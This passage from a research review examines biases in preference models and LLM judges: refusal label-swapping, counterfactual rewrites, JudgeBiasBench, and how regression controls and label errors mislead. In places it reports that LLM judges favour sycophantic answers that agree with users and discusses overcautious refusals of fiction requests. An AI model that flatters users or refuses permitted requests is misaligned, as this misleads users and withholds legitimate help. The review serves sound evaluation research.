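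3. They trained preference models from Llama 3.2 3B on the original and altered data.
4. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark that Huang and colleagues used.

On the safety questions, where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, and the model trained with 1,000 pairs swapped scored 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error.

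The label-swapping experiment is stronger evidence than the regression coefficient. Answers that refuse differ from their rivals in length, tone and the model that wrote them, and a regression can only adjust for the differences it includes. The experiment changed only the labels and kept the same prompts and answers. The score also rose as the team swapped more pairs, so an accident in a single training run is unlikely to explain the result. The labels on these pairs must have affected how the preference model scored safe and unsafe answers.

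Swapping the pairs also rewards whatever else the refusing answers had in common, such as apologies and brevity, so the experiment does not identify what voters disliked about the refusals. The gain also does not measure the harm done by the original votes alone, because each swap removes a vote against refusing and adds one for it. Deleting the same pairs would have separated the two effects. The original score of 8.9% is still evidence of harm, since a preference model that had learned nothing about safety should have scored about 25%.

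Swapping pairs chosen by a simple refusal classifier would have shown whether the autoencoder was needed, and testing the new model on harmless requests that sound dangerous would have shown whether it had started refusing too often. The paper's four example pairs are all requests for fiction, including an interview in which a plane-crash survivor hints that she ate the other passengers. Some readers would consider refusing that request overcautious and agree with the voters.

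Likewise, applying the swap to the leaderboard improves the ranking only if the refusals deserved to win. When the team applied it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Correlation and what a preference model learns

Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause people's choices, but they add that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them".

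Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice on renting and thrift shopping. In another, someone who wanted help building a first website was told about renewable-powered hosting. These examples suggest that the annotators probably rejected the answers for being off the point rather than out of hostility to environmentalism. A preference model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

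The reply is a good one for predicting how training might go wrong. Singhal and colleagues similarly found that a slight length bias in the WebGPT data became a strong one in the preference model. But the coefficient only identifies a pattern that a model could learn. The model might instead learn that irrelevant answers lose, which is correct and harmless. Finding out requires training a model and testing it, which the team did for refusals but not for sustainability.

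The reply also does not help determine whether the annotators were at fault. If they rejected irrelevant advice, they judged well, and the remedy is to collect pairs in which sustainability is relevant. Swapping their labels in that case would teach the preference model to reward irrelevant answers.

### The same method applied to LLM judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the method in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* to compare people with three LLM judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The judges chose between answers in 27,734 pairs from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. One feature was described as fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing. Its effects for GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six points lower than for people, so these two judges favoured refusals more than people did.

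Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the more readable features predicted the judges' choices less accurately. Features from the sparse autoencoder predicted those choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of the 32 had descriptions that passed the fidelity test. Features from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had descriptions that passed.

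In a separate set of legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 and the site's users agreed on the better answer only about 30% of the time. One feature described answers that clarified facts or formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology. Its effect was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit users. The regression identifies this disagreement, but someone who knows the law would have to judge whose choices were better.

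## Testing evaluators with answers rewritten in one respect

A regression can adjust for features that tend to occur together, such as refusal and brevity, only if researchers have measured them. A *counterfactual pair* avoids part of this problem. It consists of two versions of one answer, rewritten to differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. If a regression shows that longer answers win more often, researchers can use such pairs to test whether making an answer longer helps it win. Both versions have the same topic, so topic can't explain why an evaluator prefers the longer one.

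Rewriting an answer in only one respect is difficult. Researchers usually have a language model do it, and a model asked to lengthen a paragraph may also correct the spelling, change the tone or add a fact.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with these side effects by rewriting each answer twice. Starting from a short answer, it tests the effect of length in three steps.

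1. A language model makes the answer longer, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. The same model makes the result shorter, again with instructions to change nothing else.
3. The preference model scores both rewrites, and the difference between the two scores is the estimated effect of length.

A long answer goes through the rewrites in the opposite order. The calculation subtracts one rewrite's score from the other's and leaves out the original's score. Both rewrites have the language model's tidy punctuation and slightly formal tone, so the effects of these should cancel. Averaging this difference over many answers gives the average effect of the feature.

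One of the team's examples is an informal answer about the advantages of solid-state drives.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Short original | 0.134 |
| Rewritten to be longer | 0.174 |
| Rewritten again to be shorter | 0.163 |

The longer version scored 0.040 higher than the original but only 0.010 higher than the second rewrite. The other 0.030 came from changes that the second rewrite kept, probably including neater formatting. The team published scores for eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset, four of them short originals. For those four, the longer version's average gain was 0.029 over the original and 0.004 over the second rewrite. Four answers are too few to estimate the preference model's length bias, but they show that the side effects of rewriting can be larger than the effect under study.

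Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right result on average, assuming that side effects add an amount to the score that does not depend on the feature and that both rewrites have the same mix of side effects. The second assumption would fail if the model lengthened an answer by adding a useful example and shortened it by removing the example, because the difference in scores would then include the example's value. This is hard to avoid with length, because an instruction to write more usually produces more content.

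Some features also make no sense for some answers. When the team asked for a negative tone, the rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". The team checked samples by hand and used only datasets in which the feature was consistently well defined.

### Where the estimates differ from the plain association

To test the method on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a classifier that scores how positive a film review is. Length should hardly affect its scores. They selected reviews so that length and positivity were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the correlation grew, so did the difference in average score between long and short reviews, but the double-rewriting estimate of length's effect stayed close to zero.

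The team also applied both methods to three open preference models. The double-rewrite estimates were generally smaller than the plain association for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger for positive sentiment. For one model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the plain association overstated the length bias. A later model, designed to correct several of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's biases, had no length bias but penalised complex answers. This resembles what Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution, in which removing one bias changes another.

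However, the plain association is a weak baseline because it controls for no other features. A regression that included them might have come much closer to the double-rewrite estimates. The results show that controls are necessary but leave open how far a well-controlled regression would be from the truth.

### People and evaluators on the same pairs

An evaluator's response to length may simply match human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared people's and evaluators' judgments of the same counterfactual pairs, using 100 queries for each of five features.

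| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | Chatbot Arena |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | Chatbot Arena |
| Jargon | Technical terms | Chatbot Arena |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Generated questions that express an opinion |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | Questions about language-processing research |

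GPT-4o wrote an answer to each query, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, as in RATE. The evaluators were four preference models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people judged each pair of answers.

The team reports two measures for each feature.

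- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator's choice differs from that of the human majority.

The ideal skew is the human rate, which need not be 50%. An evaluator can match this rate and still disagree with people about individual pairs. For example, both may prefer the longer version in half of the pairs, but not the same half. Miscalibration detects this disagreement.

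| Feature | Skew, preference models | Skew, people | Miscalibration, preference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Below the human rate | About 50% | 40.6% |

On average, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The largest skew in the table, toward structured answers, is the least worrying because people liked those answers just as much. A regression on the models' scores would have found a large coefficient for structure, which a reader might have mistaken for a fault.

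The models failed more clearly on jargon, although they chose it less than half the time. They disagreed with people on over 50% of pairs. Given how often each chose jargon, they would have disagreed on about 49% if the models' choices had been unrelated to people's. The models' choices were therefore no help in telling when people wanted technical language.

### Sycophancy in judges and preference models

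The results for sycophancy differed between LLM judges and preference models. The three LLM judges chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With roughly 100 pairs, this gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The preference models chose the more agreeable version less often than people did.

This would be surprising if sycophancy in evaluators came mainly from training on people's choices, because the preference models had learned directly from preference data, while the judges were general chat models given a short instruction to pick the better response. However, all four preference models had learned from the same collection, and models trained on other data might have behaved differently.

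The judges may prefer agreement without preferring falsehood. One of the queries was "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", which has no correct answer. GPT-4o's rewriting instructions were to validate the user's perspective but not to go "over the top". The human annotators hadn't written the queries, so agreement may have appealed to them less than to the annotators of Anthropic's helpfulness data and Chatbot Arena voters.

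### How far the human majority can be trusted

The comparison relies on about 100 human verdicts per feature, and for some features the annotators hardly agreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. After they removed pairs with no clear winner, the average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. This means that all three annotators chose the same version in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time. (Some of the dissenting votes may have been for a tie.)

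The 33.7% human skew for length may still be a fair average. But miscalibration depends on the majority vote for each pair, and for many pairs three different annotators could have produced the opposite majority. Across the five features, annotators departed from the majority in about 22% of votes. A fourth annotator would probably have disagreed more often, because the original three helped to form the majority they were compared with. The 39.4% miscalibration for preference models is therefore less alarming than it would be if people always agreed.

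Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers annotated those answers themselves. They had the expertise to judge technical answers, which crowdworkers might have lacked. They also knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague version. The result would be more convincing if outside experts had done the annotation.

### Rewrites that change more than one feature

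Some of the rewrites also change more than the feature under study. In the vagueness example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a bulleted list with labeled items. The preference models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, so they may have picked the vague answer for its format. If many pairs are like this one, some of the vagueness skew is a preference for lists. Rewriting twice does not remove this problem, because the list appears in only one of the two versions.

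The jargon pairs compare two extremes. GPT-4o was instructed to write one version for a technically proficient audience and the other in simple language for non-experts. The 20.9% human skew therefore reflects both people's liking for plain language and their dislike of jargon. Comparing the jargon version with a normally worded answer might have produced a smaller gap.

These problems resemble those that regressions have with correlated features, but they are easier to investigate. A researcher can read the two versions, count the list items in each, and rewrite the pairs that differ in unintended ways.

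### The link with the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find out where the preference models' biases came from. The structured answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. Jargon also correlated positively with being preferred.

People tended to favor jargon in the ordinary pairs but preferred the plainer answer in the rewritten ones. A likely explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany expert knowledge, which people value, whereas rewriting adds the terms without the knowledge. A preference model trained on the ordinary pairs can learn to reward the terms themselves. The team also suggests that people's reactions may differ because features stand out more when a rewrite isolates them.

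Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong preference model. For length, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model. These correlations come from the rewritten pairs, so they describe the same gap between people and models and are not further evidence of it.

The training data explains structure and jargon better than length. Human judgments correlated with length about as much in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, so the sample shows no preference for long answers that the models could have copied. The models' preference for length may have come from elsewhere, such as the language models they were built from. Training the same model on several datasets with different imbalances would directly test how much the data matters.

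### Repair with additional training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the preference models by training them on new pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference labels. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the models' behaviour.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between the models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

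| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The researchers supplied the human verdicts for vagueness, and without that feature the average improvement would be 3 points instead of 7.

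The skew fell for all five features, including sycophancy and structure, even though the models had not been choosing the rewritten version too often for those two. This is probably because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the new pairs, so a model can learn that it makes an answer worse. To teach a model to ignore a feature, researchers should put it in the winning answer in half of the new pairs.

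In another experiment, the team combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. The skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human 33.7%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

### JudgeBiasBench

In March 2026, Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced JudgeBiasBench, a larger test that covers more evaluators, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It has 4,504 test cases for 12 kinds of bias and starts from pairs in which people have already chosen the better answer. Seven of the biases concern surface features of the answer, such as its length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the user. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash weakens the feature in the better answer and adds it to the worse one. An evaluator that gives the feature too much weight will then switch to the worse answer.

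Tests for the other five biases don't require rewriting the answer. To see whether a judge is swayed by majority opinion, for example, the team tells it that most people prefer the worse answer. Other tests swap the order of the answers or add a statement of the writer's gender or race to the better one.

Two safeguards are meant to isolate each bias. For every bias except length, the team kept only original pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. This limit is loose, and the rewriting can change the lengths again. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and discarded those in which it no longer agreed with the original human choice. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the rewrite had added the intended feature in 95% and left the order of quality unchanged in 97%.

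The main measure is the *bias sensitivity rate*, the percentage of pairs an evaluator originally judged correctly that it gets wrong after the change. The last column of the table gives the overall loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the team's counts of changed verdicts.

| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | All biases tested | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
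| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 14.2 |

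The last two evaluators are preference models, which score one answer at a time and so could be given only nine of the 12 tests. Accuracy on the original pairs was again a poor guide to bias, since the two models scored 83.0% and 83.1% but one was twice as sensitive to the biases as the other. All the evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the judges that developers use now.

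### Changes in both directions

The sensitivity rate exaggerates bias in the better judges because it counts only changes from right to wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 such changes, but it also made 291 from wrong to right. An unbiased judge that was unsure about close pairs would also change its verdicts in both directions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much stronger evidence of bias. The difference for Skywork-Reward-V2 (288 and 243) could be due to chance.

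The net loss of accuracy corrects for this but may understate the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had removed rewritten pairs that it judged differently from people, so the remaining pairs were probably easier than average. Evaluators that judge similarly to Gemini would benefit most from this filtering. Running each evaluator twice on the same unaltered pairs would show how many changes in judgement are ordinary inconsistency.

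The length results also need caution because Gemini created these pairs by shortening the better answer as well as lengthening the worse one. Some evaluators may have switched because the better answer had lost something useful. JudgeBiasBench has no human verdicts on the rewritten pairs to compare with the evaluators', apart from the small check by the two students, who were told to disregard the added feature.

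### Learning to penalise the feature

Zhou and colleagues also retrained evaluators on pairs in which the worse answer had a bias-related feature. In a preference model built on Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the sensitivity rate from 33.3% with ordinary training to 12.2%. Scores on four general benchmarks changed little, rising on three and falling by 2.6 points on the fourth.

The model seems to have done more than learn to ignore the features. With ordinary training, it was 77.0% accurate on the original pairs and 56.9% on the altered ones. After the new training, it was 75.5% accurate on the original pairs and 80.5% on the altered ones, so adding a misleading feature to the worse answer now made it more accurate. Gemini's filtering may partly explain this, but the model may also have learned to treat confident wording or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer.

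The benchmark can't detect this for the seven surface features, because they are always stronger in the worse answer. An evaluator that marked down every well-formatted answer would do very well on the formatting test. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the feature would expose it, because it would choose the worse answer in those pairs.

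## What the regressions can and cannot establish

Researchers call most of the findings in the previous sections biases, but the evidence that they are biases varies a good deal. Saying that an evaluator is biased towards long answers could mean any of four things.

- *Association*: long answers tend to get higher scores.
- *Adjusted association*: they still do when the other measured features are equal.
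- *Effect*: lengthening an answer, and changing nothing else, would raise its score.
- *Fault*: the evaluator is wrong to give the longer answer a higher score.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

| Case | Association | Adjusted association | Effect | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in preference models | Strong correlation among answers to the same prompt | Only the prompt held equal | No test of length alone | Scores follow length more closely than annotators' choices do |
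| Length in AlpacaEval | The judge usually picks the longer answer | Regression with model and instruction terms | Asking for detail raises win rates, but also changes the content | Disputed, since people also favour longer answers |
| Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena | Longer, more formatted answers win more often | Regression with model identities | No randomised trial | No standard apart from the votes |
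| Agreement in Anthropic's data | Agreeing answers win more often | Regression on 24 labelled features | Agreement not separated from persuasion | A test with known misconceptions |
| Agreement with valid and invalid claims | Agreeing answers win more often | No controls | Not tested | Undeserved agreement usually wins in two of three datasets |
| Refusals on Chatbot Arena | Refusals usually lose | Mainly word count | Swapped labels changed the trained model, but nobody varied the refusals | Disputed, since some refusals were overcautious |
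| Rewritten answers | Not the aim | Rewriting keeps other features roughly equal | Yes, as far as the rewrites change one feature | Evaluators and people disagree, most clearly about jargon and vagueness |

Only the rewriting experiments test directly for an effect, and Reber and colleagues designed their double rewrites for that purpose. Every entry in the last column includes evidence other than a coefficient, such as human choices or a list of known falsehoods.

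### From an adjusted association to an effect

Researchers can easily move from reporting an adjusted association to claiming an effect without noticing. Sharma and colleagues write that a single feature "affects" an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 points, but their regression only compares answers that already differ. The habit is widespread in other fields. According to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, researchers often report that they controlled for a variable when they really had not.

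In the made-up example with 100 pairs, the length coefficient of 0.20 came from 40 pairs of equally correct answers, in which the longer answer won 22 times. Two very different evaluators could have produced that result.

- One rewards length itself and has a 55% chance of choosing the longer answer in every pair.
- The other ignores length but likes worked examples. The longer answer contains a worked example in 10 of the 40 pairs and wins 7 of those. In the other 30 pairs it wins 15.

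Both evaluators choose the longer answer 22 times, so both get a coefficient of 0.20. Padding a short answer would improve its chances with the first evaluator but not with the second. Collecting more pairs would not reveal this difference unless someone also recorded which answers contained worked examples.

Adding every available feature to the regression is not a safe way to remove bias. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, a psychology methods paper, warns that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias as easily as remove it. One feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression is how engaging an answer is, and an answer might be engaging because it flatters the user or because it is informative. Among equally engaging answers, the flattering ones will then tend to be less informative. If the other labels don't fully capture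 that difference, it will lower the regression's estimate of flattery's effect.

### When a control contains errors

A regression can also mislead when it controls for the right variable but uses inaccurate measurements of it. The 100-pair example assumed perfect labels for correctness. Suppose instead that a random quarter of the labels in each group are wrong. Of the 60 pairs in which the longer answer is more correct, 15 are now labelled "equally correct". Of the 40 equally correct pairs, 10 are labelled "longer answer more correct". The evaluator never sees the labels, so it still chooses the longer answer in 80% of the 60 pairs and 55% of the 40.

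| Label | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer more correct | 45 + 10 = 55 | 36 + 5.5 = 41.5 | ln(41.5/13.5) = 1.123 |
| Equally correct | 30 + 15 = 45 | 16.5 + 12 = 28.5 | ln(28.5/16.5) = 0.547 |

(The half wins are averages over many possible sets of errors.)

The length coefficient is the log-odds in the pairs labelled equally correct, so it rises from 0.20 to 0.55. The correctness coefficient is the difference between the two rows, so it falls from 1.19 to 1.123 − 0.547 = 0.58. In 15 of the 45 pairs labelled equally correct, the longer answer was actually more correct, and the evaluator usually chose it. The labels don't record this difference in correctness, so the length coefficient includes its effect.

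Smaller errors have the same kind of effect.

| Wrong labels | Length coefficient | Correctness coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and the length coefficient returns to the 0.85 of the regression without any control.

More data makes this problem worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the length coefficient runs from about −0.06 to 1.15, which includes the true value of 0.20. With 10,000 pairs and the same rate of error, it runs from 0.49 to 0.61, so the researcher would be almost certain of a number nearly three times the true value.

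Even an evaluator with no preference for length could appear to have one. If the longer answer won exactly half of the equally correct pairs, the same faulty labels would produce a length coefficient of 0.41. That coefficient would not be statistically significant with 100 pairs, but it would be highly significant with 10,000.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, examine this problem in general. They begin with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, so the two are correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time after controlling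 for perceived heat.

Westfall and Yarkoni assumed that the ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, which means that 40% of the variation in the ratings came from the actual temperature. Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8. The table gives Westfall and Yarkoni's estimates of how often a standard test would find an effect that does not exist, which should happen 5% of the time.

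| Observations | Assumed correlations | False findings, reliability 0.8 | False findings, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The table gives the confounder's correlations with the feature under study and with the outcome. False findings become more common down the table even though these correlations weaken, because a large sample can detect a small distortion.

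Accuracy can overstate how reliable a label is. In the 100-pair example, labels right 90% of the time have a reliability of only 0.63, and those right 75% of the time have 0.24. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to label inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of answers. If the majority was always right, the same calculation gives the grader a reliability of about 0.72 on those answers.

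### Truthfulness labels from a language model

Sharma and colleagues do not estimate how reliable GPT-4's truthfulness labels are, and they consider occasional errors unimportant in a large dataset. Using fifteen thousand pairs does reduce the influence of chance on the coefficients. But by Westfall and Yarkoni's argument, random errors in the truthfulness labels would distort the agreement coefficient just as much as they would in a small sample.

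This distortion probably inflates the coefficient for agreement. If users are right more often than they are wrong, answers that agree with them will usually be truthful, so the coefficient will include some of the effect of truthfulness that GPT-4's labels missed. The labels for agreement also contain errors, which would tend to lower the coefficient. Without estimates of both error rates, we cannot tell whether crowdworkers' preference for agreement was larger or smaller than the regression suggests.

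Sharma and colleagues' Bayesian model does not solve the problem either, because it treats every label as correct. Westfall and Yarkoni point out that a Bayesian model has the same weakness unless it explicitly represents measurement error.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which use several measures of the same thing to estimate how reliable each one is and adjust the coefficients to account for it. Sharma and colleagues had a second set of labels, from Claude 2, which gave similar results. This does not prove that the labels were accurate, because two language models that made errors at a similar rate would also give similar results. A structural equation model of both sets could have estimated the reliability of each, provided the two language models did not tend to make the same mistakes. If they did, their agreement would make the labels look more reliable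 than they were.

With only one set of labels, a researcher can assume a range of error rates and see whether the conclusion survives. The 100-pair example is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the researcher knows only the mislabelled counts, with 28.5 wins in 45 pairs labelled equally correct and 70 wins in all 100 pairs, and assumes that 25% of the labels are wrong. Let N be the true number of equally correct pairs and W the number that the longer answer won. Then

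45 = 0.75 × N + 0.25 × (100 − N)

28.5 = 0.75 × W + 0.25 × (70 − W)

which gives N = 40 and W = 22, the true figures, and a length coefficient of 0.20. Assuming that 10% of the labels are wrong gives a coefficient of 0.47. Assuming 30% gives 18.75 wins in 37.5 pairs, or exactly half, and the preference for length disappears. Whether this evaluator favours length at all therefore depends on whether the error rate is 25% or 30%, and few studies of labelled features measure error rates that precisely.

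Measurement error also makes it hard to tell how many distinct preferences a regression has found. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of a single trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Each measure has a reliability of 0.8. With 300 observations, both measures have significant coefficients more than 65% of the time, as if they were two separate influences. GPT-4's labels for "relevant", "informative" and "rigorous" may likewise be imperfect measures of one general impression of quality, so several positive coefficients among 24 such labels are weak evidence that crowdworkers cared about several different things.

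### Uncertainty, and differences between graders

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, proposes a more general form of regression for checking LLM judges, which it calls autograders. (Magda Dubois is not the Yann Dubois who led the work on length-controlled AlpacaEval.) In the paper, a fictional researcher checks, among other things, whether her autograder is stricter than she is, favours models from its own family or prefers longer answers. All the data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about any real judge.

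For comparisons between pairs of answers, the regression for length is

log-odds that the first answer wins = baseline + pair of models + grader + (grader's length slope) × difference in length

Each grader has its own length slope, and the human researcher is one of the graders, so the analyst can test whether the autograder rewards length more than the human does. A regression on the autograder's verdicts alone cannot show this. In the model, the graders' slopes also come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimate for a grader with few comparisons toward the average. This would have suited the study of 115 Arena users described earlier, in which each user's personal ranking rested on a handful of votes per model.

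For each coefficient, the regression estimates how plausible each possible value is. *Skewed Score* summarises these estimates with a 95% *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the coefficient if the model and its prior are right. To decide whether an effect is small enough to ignore, the analyst sets a *region of practical equivalence* around zero. A common choice is log-odds from −0.18 to 0.18. An effect counts as negligible only if its whole credible interval lies inside that region.

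This is better than treating a statistically insignificant result as zero. In the 100-pair example with perfect labels, even 10,000 pairs gave an interval for the length coefficient of 0.14 to 0.26, which includes the boundary at 0.18. This suggests that the preference is small but may or may not matter.

However, analysts should not apply the usual region mechanically. LMSYS's coefficients for lists, headers and bold text all fall well within it, yet controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places on Chatbot Arena.

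The same approach can separate a consistent difference between graders from random disagreement. In one simulation, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was below zero, which suggests that the graders strongly disagreed. The regression showed that the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the autograders. After *Skewed Score* removed each grader's average leniency, agreement was much higher. Someone who saw only the first alpha value might have discarded an autograder whose main problem was harsh scoring.

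The intervals account for uncertainty from limited data, but not for errors in the features or for influences missing from the model. In the simulated length example, the autograder has a positive slope on length, from which the paper infers that it is more likely to choose longer outputs "irrespective of their intrinsic quality". But the regression does not measure the quality of individual answers. The terms for pairs of models capture only average differences, so if a model's longer answers were also its better ones, a fair autograder would have a positive slope too.

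### Other limits of a coefficient

Unmeasured quality can look like a preference for a surface feature. In the ordinary training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A regression on those pairs would have shown a preference for jargon, but the results from the rewritten pairs contradict this.

*Correlated features* affect each other's coefficients. On Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for lists fell by 72% once LMSYS controlled for length. Measurement error also biases the coefficients, because a program counts tokens exactly but a language model makes mistakes when it labels tone or truthfulness. If length is correlated with one of these labeled features, the regression tends to attribute some of that feature's effect to length. This may explain part of the drop in the tone coefficients when LMSYS's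 successors added length.

Removing the effect of a mediator such as length can also remove the effect of useful content. AlpacaEval's length correction gave concise answers from Llama 3 70B a win rate more than three times the one they received from people in length-matched comparisons. The correction seems to have credited short answers with explanations they did not contain.

Averages can hide opposite effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also divided their comparisons by how much was at stake for the user. On Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Across all stakes, the two margins are similar, at 8.6 and 10.6 points. A developer who saw only these overall margins would not know that people on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most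 when it could do the most harm, while the preference nearly disappeared in Anthropic's data.

A coefficient near zero does not show that an evaluator is unbiased. The estimate may be imprecise, the feature may vary too rarely to show an effect, or opposite reactions to it may cancel out. Such cancelling may explain the tiny coefficient for very negative answers on Chatbot Arena.

For some features, a coefficient of zero indicates a problem. A judge that ignored factual errors would have a coefficient of zero for correctness. A judge that ignored whether an answer agreed with a user's mistake would have a coefficient of zero for agreement, and would prefer a well-written answer that repeated the mistake to a clumsy one that corrected it. An audit that looked only for large coefficients would miss both problems.

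### Why no coefficient can show a fault

Even a perfect estimate of an effect would not show that the evaluator was wrong, because the regression uses only the evaluator's verdicts and the features of the answers, and neither shows which answer should have won. A judge that rewards length might judge tutorials well and text messages badly, with the same coefficient in both cases.

Most people want an evaluator to reward correctness, but a regression that includes it cannot establish how much the evaluator should reward it. In the 100-pair example, whether the correctness coefficient of 1.19 is high enough depends on what the answers are for. A doctor reading a drug dosage might want correctness to outweigh everything else, while someone choosing a birthday poem would hardly care about it.

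A few effects, such as that of an answer's position on the screen, are so obviously biases that nobody bothers to say so. But length, formatting and agreement are each sometimes what the user needs, so researchers who call a preference for one of them a bias have to say what they are comparing it with.

### Human choices as the standard

Researchers most often compare evaluators with people. Dubois and colleagues, in their work on length-controlled AlpacaEval, treat Chatbot Arena as a "silver standard", but concede that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measure evaluators against people's choices, and *Skewed Score* suggests treating human scores as a form of ground truth when comparing human graders with autograders.

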